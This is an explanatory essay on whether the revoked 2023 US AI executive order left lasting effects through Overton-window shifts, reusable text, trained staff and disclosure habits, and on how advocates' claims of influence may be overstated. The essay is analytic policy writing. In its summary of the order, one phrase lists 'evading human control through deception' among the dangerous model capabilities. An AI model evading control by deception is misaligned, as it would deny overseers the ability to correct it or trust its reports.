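# Whether reversed AI policies leave lasting value through norms, precedent and personnel

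## What it means for an AI policy to be reversed and still leave something behind

A public policy is reversed when it is formally repealed, revoked or replaced. Some of its effects can continue afterward. Officials who joined the government to run a program may stay on, and the drafters of a later rule may copy a definition from the reversed policy.

The best-known reversal in US AI policy is that of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a successor can cancel it without a vote in Congress. Some supporters of Biden's order say it continued to shape AI policy after Trump revoked it. Others doubt that anyone can show this, or think the later policies would have come about anyway.

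### Terms

A residue is any effect, good or bad, that a policy still has after its reversal and that would not exist if the government had never adopted it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy (the counterfactual), so a claim of residue always rests partly on an argument about what else was going on at the time.

The usual mistake is to credit a reversed policy for a later one when an outside event or earlier policy explains both. For example, Biden's 2023 order and the order Trump signed in its place three days after the revocation define "artificial intelligence" the same way, but both take the definition from the same passage of federal statute. The match is therefore no evidence that Trump's staff borrowed it from Biden's.

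The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme. A policy that lasts only a year might still move the window, and a later government might then act where it would otherwise have held back.

A residue is different from the benefits that a policy delivered while it was in force, though people often confuse the two. The White House (2024) reported that by October 2024 the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program launched under the order, had given more than 150 research teams access to computing power and other resources. The research those teams did that year would count in the order's favor even if nothing of the program had survived past January 2025.

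Parts of a policy that nobody repealed also need separate treatment. Revoking an order does not automatically cancel the rules that agencies issued while carrying it out. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, had finalized a rule requiring transparency about algorithms in certified health software. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, a January 2025 article in the National Law Review by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, said it was unclear whether the revocation affected final rules of this kind. If such a rule stays in force, the reversal was partial, and the rule's effects come from current policy. The distinction is less clear when new officials review an inherited program and choose to keep or expand it. That choice is a new decision, and the program's influence on it counts as something left behind only if they would have chosen differently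 had the program not existed.

### What the 2023 order required

Section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contained the provisions that most directly affected AI companies. They applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

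Anyone developing such a model, or intending to, had to give the government ongoing reports on their training plans and the security around them. The reports also had to cover who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Biden imposed these rules under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute. The requirements compelled disclosure but gave the government no power to block a model's release.

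Until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

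Most of the order assigned tasks to the government. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies with lead responsibility for them. The largest group, 21 requirements, dealt with hiring and keeping AI specialists in government. About 72 percent of the requirements had a fixed deadline, and 94 percent of those deadlines fell within a year. The paper suggested two possible reasons for the short deadlines: agencies had already started many of the tasks, or the White House wanted to finish as much as possible before a new president could revoke the order. If the second reason is right, the people who wrote the order planned for its reversal from the start.

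### Implementation by January 2025

At the end of January 2024, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every task due in the first 90 days and that Commerce was already using the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. On the order's first anniversary, it announced that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due that year on schedule. Companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, training plans and large clusters, and agencies had hired over 250 AI practitioners.

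Outside checks support much of this, though to differing degrees. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) looked for public evidence on the 21 requirements that were due by the 90-day mark and that the White House called complete. It verified 11 as fully implemented and 8 as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other 2. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of 69. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined were fully implemented. GAO's auditors could read internal documents and interview officials, and they had picked requirements with clear deliverables. Stanford used only public sources, so its lower figures reflect what agencies disclosed as much as what they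 did.

Company reporting is the hardest part to judge because Commerce did not reveal what developers told it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in September 2024 that the department had collected initial responses to a mandatory survey from major developers and computing providers, so reporting did take place. That same month, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Little else is public, and the record doesn't show whether any official used the reports to prevent a harm.

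A few tasks were due after the change of president. They included founding at least four new National AI Research Institutes by April 2025 and issuing guidance on labeling and authenticating government AI content by June (Axios, 2024).

### Revocation and replacement

Trump had promised during the campaign to rescind the order, which his platform described as a hindrance to innovation that imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. He revoked it within hours of his inauguration through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda in a single list. The 2023 order appeared between one on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The new order's statement of purpose dealt with diversity programs, immigration, climate and inflation, and did not mention AI. The new order also directed two senior White House officials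 to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders.

Even some of the new president's allies in the industry had trouble saying what was wrong with the AI order. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, attended the inaugural festivities. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), he called the order too long but declined to name a harmful provision and said there were parts "that we strongly agree with".

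On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) a week later. The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three presidential advisers were to start immediately reviewing all actions taken under the 2023 order against that goal. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with it, or propose to do so, but could keep the rest. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on government use and purchase of AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

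Trump was also selective about which of Biden's other AI orders he revoked. Two orders touching on AI that Biden signed in January 2025, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity, were still in force two days after the inauguration, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).

### Which parts the revocation could reach

*Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, by David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts the order's output into standalone projects, guidelines, programs and regulations. The group had a stake because it had led a coalition asking Congress to authorize the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department that rested on separate legal authority and survived the revocation. The division is still useful because each kind of output depends to a different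 degree on continued government support.

Standalone projects were finished work, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to the risks of generative AI. Robusto expected them to survive unless the new administration had a specific objection. Even if an agency withdraws a report, people who have read it still know what it said. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," Alexandra Reeve Givens of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology told The Philadelphia Inquirer. She said companies and state governments were already drawing on the reports.

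Guidelines were more vulnerable to reversal, since officials follow them only while someone in authority supports them. The budget office's first memorandum had required agencies to put safeguards on any use of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Trump's replacement order named both memoranda by number, and the budget office then issued two new ones, according to GAO.

Programs need staff and money every year. The instruction that founded the National AI Research Resource was revoked on 20 January 2025, and Robusto thought the program might continue until the pilot's planned end in January 2026 without taking on new projects. Instead, the National Science Foundation, which runs it, has since established a permanent operations center and counts over 800 research projects supported since 2024. The new administration had its own reasons to keep the program. Trump's AI Action Plan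 gave the program a role in building partnerships with the private sector, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026).

Regulations did worst. Commerce proposed the rule for cloud companies in January 2024 and the quarterly reporting rule that September, but finalized neither before Biden left office. Trump then stopped both with a freeze on new regulations on his first day in office. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty to submit safety-test results ended the same day.

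The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, concluded that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks before Biden left. This is right for tasks with an end point, but much less true of duties meant to continue. Stanford's count included 42 requirements without a deadline, many of which called for regular or continuous action, and the reporting duty on developers had no end date either. Although Trump had few tasks left to repeal, the revocation removed nearly everything the order compelled AI developers to do.

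### How a reversed policy might still matter

Before the 2024 election some observers already expected the order's influence to outlast it. Axios (2024) predicted that norms it had established inside agencies would continue. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of the specifications agencies had drawn up that for the next president "it won't make sense to throw those specs away and start from scratch". These were forecasts, and Carson's came from an advocate. Four channels could carry such an influence:

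- A government that adopts a policy may widen the Overton window, so that later politicians can back something similar at less risk to themselves.
- The policy may supply a template, meaning a definition, threshold, procedure or text that later drafters copy or adapt.
- People who learned the work under the policy, and the offices they built, may be available when a later government wants the same work done.
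- Companies that have once disclosed their safety tests may find that legislators, journalists and customers expect them to go on doing so.

A short-lived policy win deserves more credit if it shapes later policy through norms, precedent and personnel. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. If the 2023 order made that step easier, the people who worked for the 2023 order deserve some of the credit. But if new AI capabilities would have led any administration to do the same, they deserve credit only for what the 2023 order achieved in its fifteen months.

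How much a reversed policy leaves behind also affects what advocates should pursue next. An advocate with limited time may have to choose between an executive order that a sympathetic president will sign this year and a statute that could take far longer but that no later president can cancel alone. Pursuing the order makes more sense if it would leave a lot of value behind even after being reversed. The case for waiting for the statute is stronger if the order would leave little, and stronger still if it would do lasting harm. Some Republicans in Congress objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI companies, and if that fight made them warier of later reporting rules, that wariness should also be counted among the policy's lasting effects.

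## The case that reversed policies have lasting value

Long before Trump revoked the 2023 order, some of its supporters predicted that it would matter mainly through later laws. One of them commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), a blog survey of the first responses. The commenter thought the order's main effect was to bring ideas such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into official documents, where later rules could refer to them, and that its actual demands were secondary. The commenter argued that a new fire standard for restaurants is fairly easy to pass because politicians already know what a restaurant is and officials already keep track of them. Passing it would be much harder if the drafters had to explain the concept first.

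So the argument predates the order's reversal and is more than a consolation for its supporters. But the commenter had in mind definitions that remained in force, and the order's definitions have had no legal force since January 2025. They can now contribute only if people remember them and choose to use them again.

The strongest version of the argument is that adopting a policy involves work that a repeal can't undo. To carry out the 2023 order, officials had to decide what its terms covered and how to collect the reports, and companies had to work out what they could tell the government. Politicians could see whether voters objected. A later government that wants a similar policy can start from what these people learned, even if its leaders dislike the president who signed the original.

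### Policy windows

The argument relies heavily on a theory from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently: attention to problems, the development of solutions, and politics. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood as part of politics. Major change becomes possible when the streams meet in a short "policy window", which a crisis or accident can open. During that window, people are paying attention to the problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have a reason and a chance to adopt it.

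Policy windows are short, and most close before anyone can use them, so a solution may have to be ready before one opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often jumps to another problem before officials can consider their options from scratch.

Mass Driver's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how suddenly political attention can shift. In the summer of 2001, Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, and President George W. Bush was negotiating a guest-worker program with Mexico. Politicians dropped both after the attacks of 11 September.

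The same post estimates that legislation is slow by comparison. An AI safety bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support already lined up might have led to regulations taking effect by October 2027. Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass it. The responsible agency would then spend several months hiring staff and several more drafting rules, and companies would get a few months to prepare. Public alarm after an accident could easily fade in that time. An agency that still had trained staff and a usable text from an earlier policy could shorten the hiring and drafting.

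Kingdon called people who bring the streams together "policy entrepreneurs" and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). Campaigners have turned the theory into practical advice. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* tells them to have a proposal ready and the problem well documented before a window opens. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends building plans and capacity for a sudden shift in the Overton window, most plausibly after an AI disaster.

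Cairney (2017) notes that the theory's concepts are flexible enough to apply in most contexts, and that most scholars apply them superficially. Someone could therefore claim, after almost any new policy, that an older one had made it easier to adopt. That claim is weak without evidence that officials drew on the older policy when the window opened.

A policy can also be useful preparation without being enacted. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), the lobbying group where Mass Driver worked, had written a model bill with thresholds based partly on computing power and an office to keep them up to date. No legislature had passed the bill, but officials could still have used it in a crisis. If a draft would have served just as well, the reversed policy deserves no extra credit for being available. Its supporters have to show that putting it into practice added something, such as experience of what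 companies can report or knowledge of which legal objections to expect.

### How the four channels would work

**The Overton window.** When a president adopts a policy, officials and companies begin to treat it as ordinary government business. If the harms that critics predicted don't appear, the next politician to propose something similar can point to the precedent and takes less political risk. This effect survives a repeal only if politicians remember the policy as something a reasonable government did. If they remember it as the other party's mistake, the range of politically acceptable policies may end up narrower than before.

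Opponents of the 2023 order feared a similar effect. In Mowshowitz's survey, many of them treated its modest reporting rules as the start of a slide toward heavy regulation. The investor Paul Graham worried that the order was a move to regulate computing power, and Mowshowitz, who favored such regulation, agreed that the order was partly meant to "lay groundwork" for it. This agreement gives the prediction some support, since opponents had no wish to flatter the order, but both sides had reasons to exaggerate its effects.

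Advocates have since applied the same reasoning to a Trump policy. POLITICO's *Trump’s AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026) reported that supporters of tougher rules saw the voluntary June 2026 order as a step toward mandatory vetting, and quoted Brad Carson as saying, "They have exploded the Overton window."

The text of a repealed policy is the easiest part to keep because it stays public. While a policy is in force, agencies and companies learn how its definitions work in practice. A later drafter can use the text as a template and copy the parts that worked, which saves time and gives companies wording their lawyers already know. The drafter doesn't have to admit where the wording came from, so partisan hostility to the original is less of an obstacle here than it is to shifting the Overton window. But the drafter has to know the text and prefer it to the alternatives.

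Mowshowitz thought the computing threshold was the most important part of the order, and he knew of no other workable way to gauge how dangerous a model might be. He also gave reasons to think that a later government could go wrong by copying the number without reconsidering it. As computing power grows, a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would cover more and more models, including harmless ones. But better algorithms and data would let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so the threshold might need to come down.

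A new program forces an agency to hire people, who then learn what to ask AI developers and whom to call at each company. If the program is cancelled and a later government wants similar work done, those people can begin at once. This benefit lasts only while they stay in a relevant post or somewhere the government can easily recruit them from. Their knowledge must also be current, and it may not stay current for long in a field that changes as fast as AI.

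Advocates outside government learn too. Mass Driver argues that people get better at politics mainly by doing it, just as a pediatrician can't learn the job by publishing journal articles, and that major policy changes usually depend on relationships built over time. A campaign for a policy that was soon reversed would still have given its organizers practice and contacts. But a losing campaign would have done the same, so most of this benefit comes from campaigning rather than from the policy.

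**Expectations of disclosure.** A company that must report its safety tests has to set up a way to run and record them. Once outsiders know that such results exist, a company that stops sharing them may seem to be hiding something. Some critics of the 2023 order thought that reporting rules might discourage companies from testing at all. Mowshowitz shared this worry but expected the rules to encourage testing overall, because a company with no tests to report would stand out.

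After a repeal, companies remain under pressure to report only if someone notices when they stop and can penalize them for it, as a large customer or a state legislature might. The 2023 order was poorly suited to creating that pressure among the public, because Commerce did not publish the companies' reports and readers and customers never got used to seeing them.

Knowledge gained from reporting may also outlast the rule that required it. In the discussion of *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one participant argued that practices such as testing and incident reporting produce the data needed to tell whether modest safety measures are enough. If the reports are unpublished, though, the knowledge stays with the officials who read them, and the government may lose it when they leave.

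### The exchange under "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now"

In May 2025, four months after the revocation, readers of a post by Mass Driver argued about whether the 2023 order had been worth having. In the post, Mass Driver urged funders of AI policy work to move money from research to advocacy. Mass Driver took seriously the objection that advocates might tie AI safety to one party and so turn the other against it, but thought roughly four hours of training per person would deal with the problem.

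A commenter replied that the damage had already happened, and that advocates' choice of words had nothing to do with it. The commenter said advocates had brought technical proposals to the Biden administration, which was then in power, and its adoption of some of them "was enough to create lasting Republican opposition" to something that had been fairly neutral.

Another commenter, apparently the one Mass Driver called John, doubted that the opposition would last. Republicans in Congress were showing interest in protecting AI whistleblowers that same week. In this view, they opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly. The first commenter hoped this was right but claimed no special insight.

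Mass Driver largely sided with John. Republican staffers had not seemed hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, even in 2025, and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's official position. But Mass Driver thought it had been careless to seek an order that only one party supported, and that advocates should first have found at least some Republicans willing to endorse their proposals publicly.

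The commenter replied that many people had expected Congress to do nothing significant soon, which made executive action attractive to anyone who thought time was short. If there was enough time, the commenter was fairly optimistic about a different plan, in which advocates would prepare legislation for Congress to use when it was ready to act. Mass Driver said this had been CAIP's main strategy. The group had also urged Congress to pass its bill immediately, without much hope that it would.

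Mass Driver then argued that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and release it anyway. Mass Driver added that a reasonable chance of safety required further policies, which going around Congress had made harder to pass, and wrote, "It's not clear to me what the overall theory of change was".

The order's defender conceded that this might be right, but had thought the order was good at the time. The defender said it had made safety evaluations at AI companies more visible and had "brought regulation of training, as well as deployment, more into the Overton window". The defender also argued that, even with no further rules, having to report bad results would give a company a strong incentive to have fewer of them. Mass Driver didn't answer either point, and replied that the real issue was whether bipartisan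 advocacy could backfire, which Mass Driver said it could not.

Both sides favored preparing for a moment when Congress would act, but they disagreed about whether an order signed by one president counted as preparation or hindered it.

Only the Overton window point in the order's defense is clearly about lasting value. The other point, the incentive created by reporting, had lasting value only if companies kept their better habits after the duty ended. Neither side offered much evidence. The defender recalled an impression from 2023, and Mass Driver relied on conversations with staffers while defending a rival campaign's strategy.

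Mass Driver's own post also complicates the charge that the 2023 order made later laws harder to pass. The policy writer Anton Leicht had warned that badly timed advocacy can strengthen opposition. Mass Driver replies that a serious bill will meet opposition whenever it is introduced, so advocates don't change the total amount. If that were true of all opposition, the order couldn't have created any either. The two claims are consistent only if companies would resist regulation in any case, while a party's resistance depends on who adopts the policy and how. That is plausible, but then Republican hostility counts against the order only to the extent that a bipartisan bill would have avoided it.

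### What the argument depends on

A reversed policy can leave some value behind even if only one of the three channels (norms, precedent or personnel) works. Showing that it helped bring about a later policy is harder, and which channels must have worked for that to be true depends on why the later government acted.

If there was no crisis between the reversal and a later law, the argument depends on the reversed policy having shifted the Overton window, making politicians more willing to act. Trained staff and a ready text are little use to a government that doesn't want them, so those channels can help but are not required. If a crisis changed politicians' minds, the reversed policy need not have shifted the window, but its text or former staff must have made the response faster or better than it would otherwise have been. Neither version of the argument requires expectations of disclosure,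 though these can do good without any new law if companies go on testing more carefully than they would have.

Each channel also implies something that an observer could check.

| Channel | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Overton window | The politicians behind the later policy already supported something like it before the reversed one, or politicians became less willing to back such measures because of it. |
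| Templates | The later text shares nothing distinctive with the reversed policy, or both took the shared wording from an older source. |
| Staff and offices | The people who learned the work had left before the later government needed them, and new staff started from scratch. |
| Expectations of disclosure | Companies stopped disclosing when the duty ended and paid no price for it, or had disclosed just as much before the policy. |

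## The case that leftover effects are overcredited

Many of the people who credit the 2023 order with lasting effects supported it while it was in force, so they may have a motive to overstate them. But most of the sceptics' case doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Many things happen before a new policy, which makes it hard to single out one as the cause, and visible harms might have made politicians worry about AI even without the order. Sceptics also point out that advocates usually report on their own success, and that a reversed policy may leave behind more harm than good.

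### Many causes at once

Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt described the attribution problem in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They wrote for foundations that wanted to know whether their grants to campaigning groups had worked. A charity that serves breakfasts can count them every day, but a campaign for a new law may seem to achieve nothing for decades and then succeed suddenly. Several groups will then each claim to have been decisive.

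Teles and Schmitt's main example is two American campaigns with opposite results. Health care reformers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, worked out a plan in advance and held years of talks with interest groups that could have blocked it. Congress passed their reform in 2010. Campaigners for a cap-and-trade system to limit carbon emissions had also spent more than a decade building support, including from large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. Someone who studied only the health care campaign would probably have credited its methods, although similar methods had failed on climate.

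In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates can load the bullet, but whether they succeed on a given day depends mostly on chance. Preparation still matters, as in the policy-window argument, but Teles concluded that a later success is weak evidence of how good the preparation was, and that people "almost always overinterpret" such moments.

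Research on lobbying has the same problem. *Studying honest answers to sensitive issues in politics* (Pitsch and Wenzelburger, 2025) reviews ways of measuring influence and warns against equating it with access or success. A group can meet the right officials and get the law it wanted even if the law passed for unrelated reasons.

Part of this objection is only about how to divide credit among groups. If ten organizations together persuaded Biden to sign the 2023 order, a funder may never learn what its own grantee contributed, but that doesn't change how much the order influenced later policy.

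The harder task is to separate the order's effect from that of everything else that came before a later policy. This is easier for narrow claims. Some researchers use process tracing, which follows a decision step by step through the available evidence. Pitsch and Wenzelburger cite a study of Germany's lobby register, which parliament adopted after a lobbying scandal. The study traced how a network of interest groups came to dominate the public debate and how that led to the law. A researcher could similarly trace a definition in a new AI rule by finding out who wrote it and which texts they consulted. It is much harder to trace whether the order changed the political climate.

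Teles and Schmitt did not deny that such broad effects exist. They wrote that state welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s changed the whole debate and encouraged policymakers to attempt more ambitious national changes. But they gave no more evidence for this than AI advocates usually give for their own claims.

### Concern that would have risen anyway

Leicht (2024) made the common-cause objection in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a few weeks before Trump revoked the order. Leicht argued that AI would probably do some medium-sized damage before it became seriously dangerous, and that this damage would raise awareness without help from advocates.

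The events of 2026 give this some support, though damage done by AI systems was only part of the trigger. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several public resignations from AI companies. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, which warned that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, drew more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first two days.

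Lichtenberg's explanation is that public opinion turned against data centers in between. Polls first showed majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. If Lichtenberg is right, anger over power bills helped make the public and politicians receptive to a warning they had mostly ignored since 2023. An advocate who saw only the change in mood could easily have credited it to years of work on AI safety.

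The comparison is imperfect because senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's account. Chance may also have contributed. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. No one can rule out that the earlier warnings had also made Coxon's easier to believe.

A common cause can explain why a government decided to act, but not necessarily what it then did. For example, reports that the White House was considering mandatory testing of AI models appeared while officials were meeting companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model that might pose a serious threat to cybersecurity, according to Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Alarm about Mythos could explain the timing, but not why officials considered testing in particular or who was available to do it. The objection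 therefore weakens claims about the Overton window much more than claims about templates or staff.

Leicht acknowledged that the argument assumes risks will grow fairly smoothly. If AI suddenly became very dangerous, there might be no smaller disasters to alarm people first, and the concern that advocates had built early would be worth much more.

### Advocates reporting on their own success

Teles and Schmitt wrote that all advocates "have profound incentives to overstate their own importance." Innovation Network, which advises nonprofits on evaluation, gives one reason. Many campaigns outlast their grants, and groups with reporting requirements may exaggerate their ability to achieve a big win. Funders also need to justify their spending. Schmitt told Firetail that much evaluation is "just self-justification".

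Advocates can say "it shifted the debate" after any defeat, which makes it an especially convenient claim. In 2026 Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, lost a primary in which Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI investors, had opposed him. Brad Carson, whose rival network of campaign funds was on the losing side, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", as quoted by Encode. One of Carson's reasons was that the race had shown the strength of the AI safety movement's fundraising, but that would be true even if the money had achieved nothing. Carson also said that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. That claim is better because someone could check it, for instance by interviewing people at OpenAI.

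Citations, media coverage and downloads are easy to verify, but they show only that people noticed a report. Some funders treat these as objective measures of influence. Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, replying to Teles and Schmitt for the Walton Family Foundation, gave the example of a report on teacher evaluation that the foundation had helped pay for. The US education secretary cited the report in a speech, and they called the citation "clear and objective evidence" of impact. For a second report, the foundation's measures included media coverage and downloads. The secretary may have cited the first report because he already agreed with it.

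AI policy groups publish similar evidence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In support, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists more than 200 parliamentarians briefed, over 110 UK lawmakers who backed the campaign and 160,000 messages from constituents. These numbers are evidence of a great deal of work and access, but not of what Parliament would have debated without the campaign. Andrea comes closest to a counterfactual in remarking that lawmakers often hadn't heard of the risks before a meeting and left it supporting the campaign. The briefings may well have changed those lawmakers' minds, though some might have heard the same warnings elsewhere within months.

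lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, tried to do better by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. With about three staff on the task, ControlAI had signed up 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to reach 246. The assessment came from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclosed. It is good evidence that ControlAI recruits quickly, but a fast recruiter may still change no policy. It also treats the newness of the issue as a handicap, when a new issue that is constantly in the news might be easier to recruit for.

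A researcher could trace one item in the same assessment, an amendment that a cross-party group of MPs proposed in March 2026. It would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. An MP who supports ControlAI had drafted it with the group's input. As of the assessment in May, the House of Commons had not considered it.

The best-known claim of success after a defeat concerns the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. No company paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that the letter was never expected to bring an immediate pause and that it had succeeded in starting a conversation. As evidence, he pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans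 wanted some kind of pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) likewise suggested that the organizers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding over the longer term.

All of this followed the letter, but it also followed the releases of ChatGPT, less than five months before the letter, and GPT-4, in the same month as the letter. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the letter had "sparked a global debate", but also that the concern it represented was already widespread and growing fast. If so, some of the hearings would probably have taken place anyway. The letter may still have helped in the way Tegmark intended, by making people less afraid to voice worries they already had. Statements from politicians who spoke up because of the letter would be better evidence of this than polls.

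Other groups report on the people they train, which is relevant to the personnel question. GovAI, a research center, reported that alumni of its programs had gone to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. IAPS, a think tank, chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025. But a program that accepts about one applicant in 190 can pick people who would have done well without it. Comparing their careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed selection would better show what the training added.

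Nobody seems to have measured how often AI policy groups overstate their influence, so the charge that they do it routinely is unproven. The closest study covers American lobbyists in general. In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler compared interviews with 776 lobbyists, which other researchers had conducted for a 1993 book, with the outcomes of the 77 proposals the interviews covered. They estimate that 31 percent of lobbyists on the losing side said they had achieved most or all of their goals, compared with 66 percent on the winning side. Some of the losers had probably won concessions, but in about 7 percent of cases, lobbyists claimed complete success when the outcome was the opposite of what they wanted.

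Lobbyists with high incomes and experience in Congress were the most likely to overrate themselves. Those working for public interest groups, which most AI safety organizations resemble, tended to underrate their success. The study therefore gives little reason to assume that AI safety advocates overestimate their influence. It is weaker evidence about what advocates tell donors, because the lobbyists were speaking anonymously to academics, not seeking funding.

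Lyons and colleagues also found that averaging lobbyists' ratings partly corrects this problem. A single lobbyist's rating had a correlation of only 0.37 with the actual outcome, while the average rating of everyone on the same side of an issue had a correlation of 0.63. Someone assessing a reversed AI policy could similarly ask many of the people involved, including its opponents. This would correct for individual boasting, but not for a belief that all of them share.

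Memory may distort the answers in the other direction. Elmore, who organizes the protest group PauseAI US, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that once an idea becomes acceptable, people forget they ever found it extreme. Elmore lists several changes since 2023, such as former senator Mitt Romney calling extinction risk from AI the highest national priority. The list doesn't separate the effects of advocacy from those of events. But if Elmore is right about memory, politicians interviewed years later will understate how much their views changed, and what they said at the time will be more reliable.

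### Effects that do harm

Leicht's point about later harms was part of a larger argument that early AI safety policy might have left the cause worse off. ChatGPT had opened a policy window in late 2022, and groups worried about advanced AI worked hard to use it. Two years later, California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models, had failed, and the 2023 order was in danger. The EU's AI Act had passed but was unpopular in the member states most important to AI. Leicht thought Britain was an exception, since its new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of the Conservatives' safety commitments. But Leicht doubted that all this effort had much improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028.

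Leicht weighed this small gain against the damage to advocates' credibility. To justify strict rules for AI systems that did not exist yet, advocates had to describe frightening possibilities. They usually hedged, but politicians remembered the frightening part. Some came to think AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent problem than the evidence later suggested, and advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility. Rules against future dangers are also hard to make popular, because companies face the paperwork immediately while the public sees no benefit for years.

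Alliances also had drawbacks. In Europe, advocates who wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models ended up defending the whole law alongside groups with quite different aims. In California, support for SB 1047 from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made it easier to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI adoption. Some civil society groups suspected that the leading AI companies favored testing requirements for their own benefit. Leicht expected the bill's opponents to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and had learned which arguments worked.

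Leicht saw one major success, the government AI safety institutes. They had built expertise and met little resistance when governments founded them. They had also mostly stayed out of party conflict, so their advice would carry weight when risks became more concrete and another policy window opened. Leicht suggested that advocates should have spent more of the first window funding and protecting the institutes, and fought for binding rules later.

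Much as Leicht expected, organized opposition grew in 2025 and 2026, and concern rose in response to events. But politicians such as the Republican senator Ted Cruz still took new warnings seriously despite the earlier ones.

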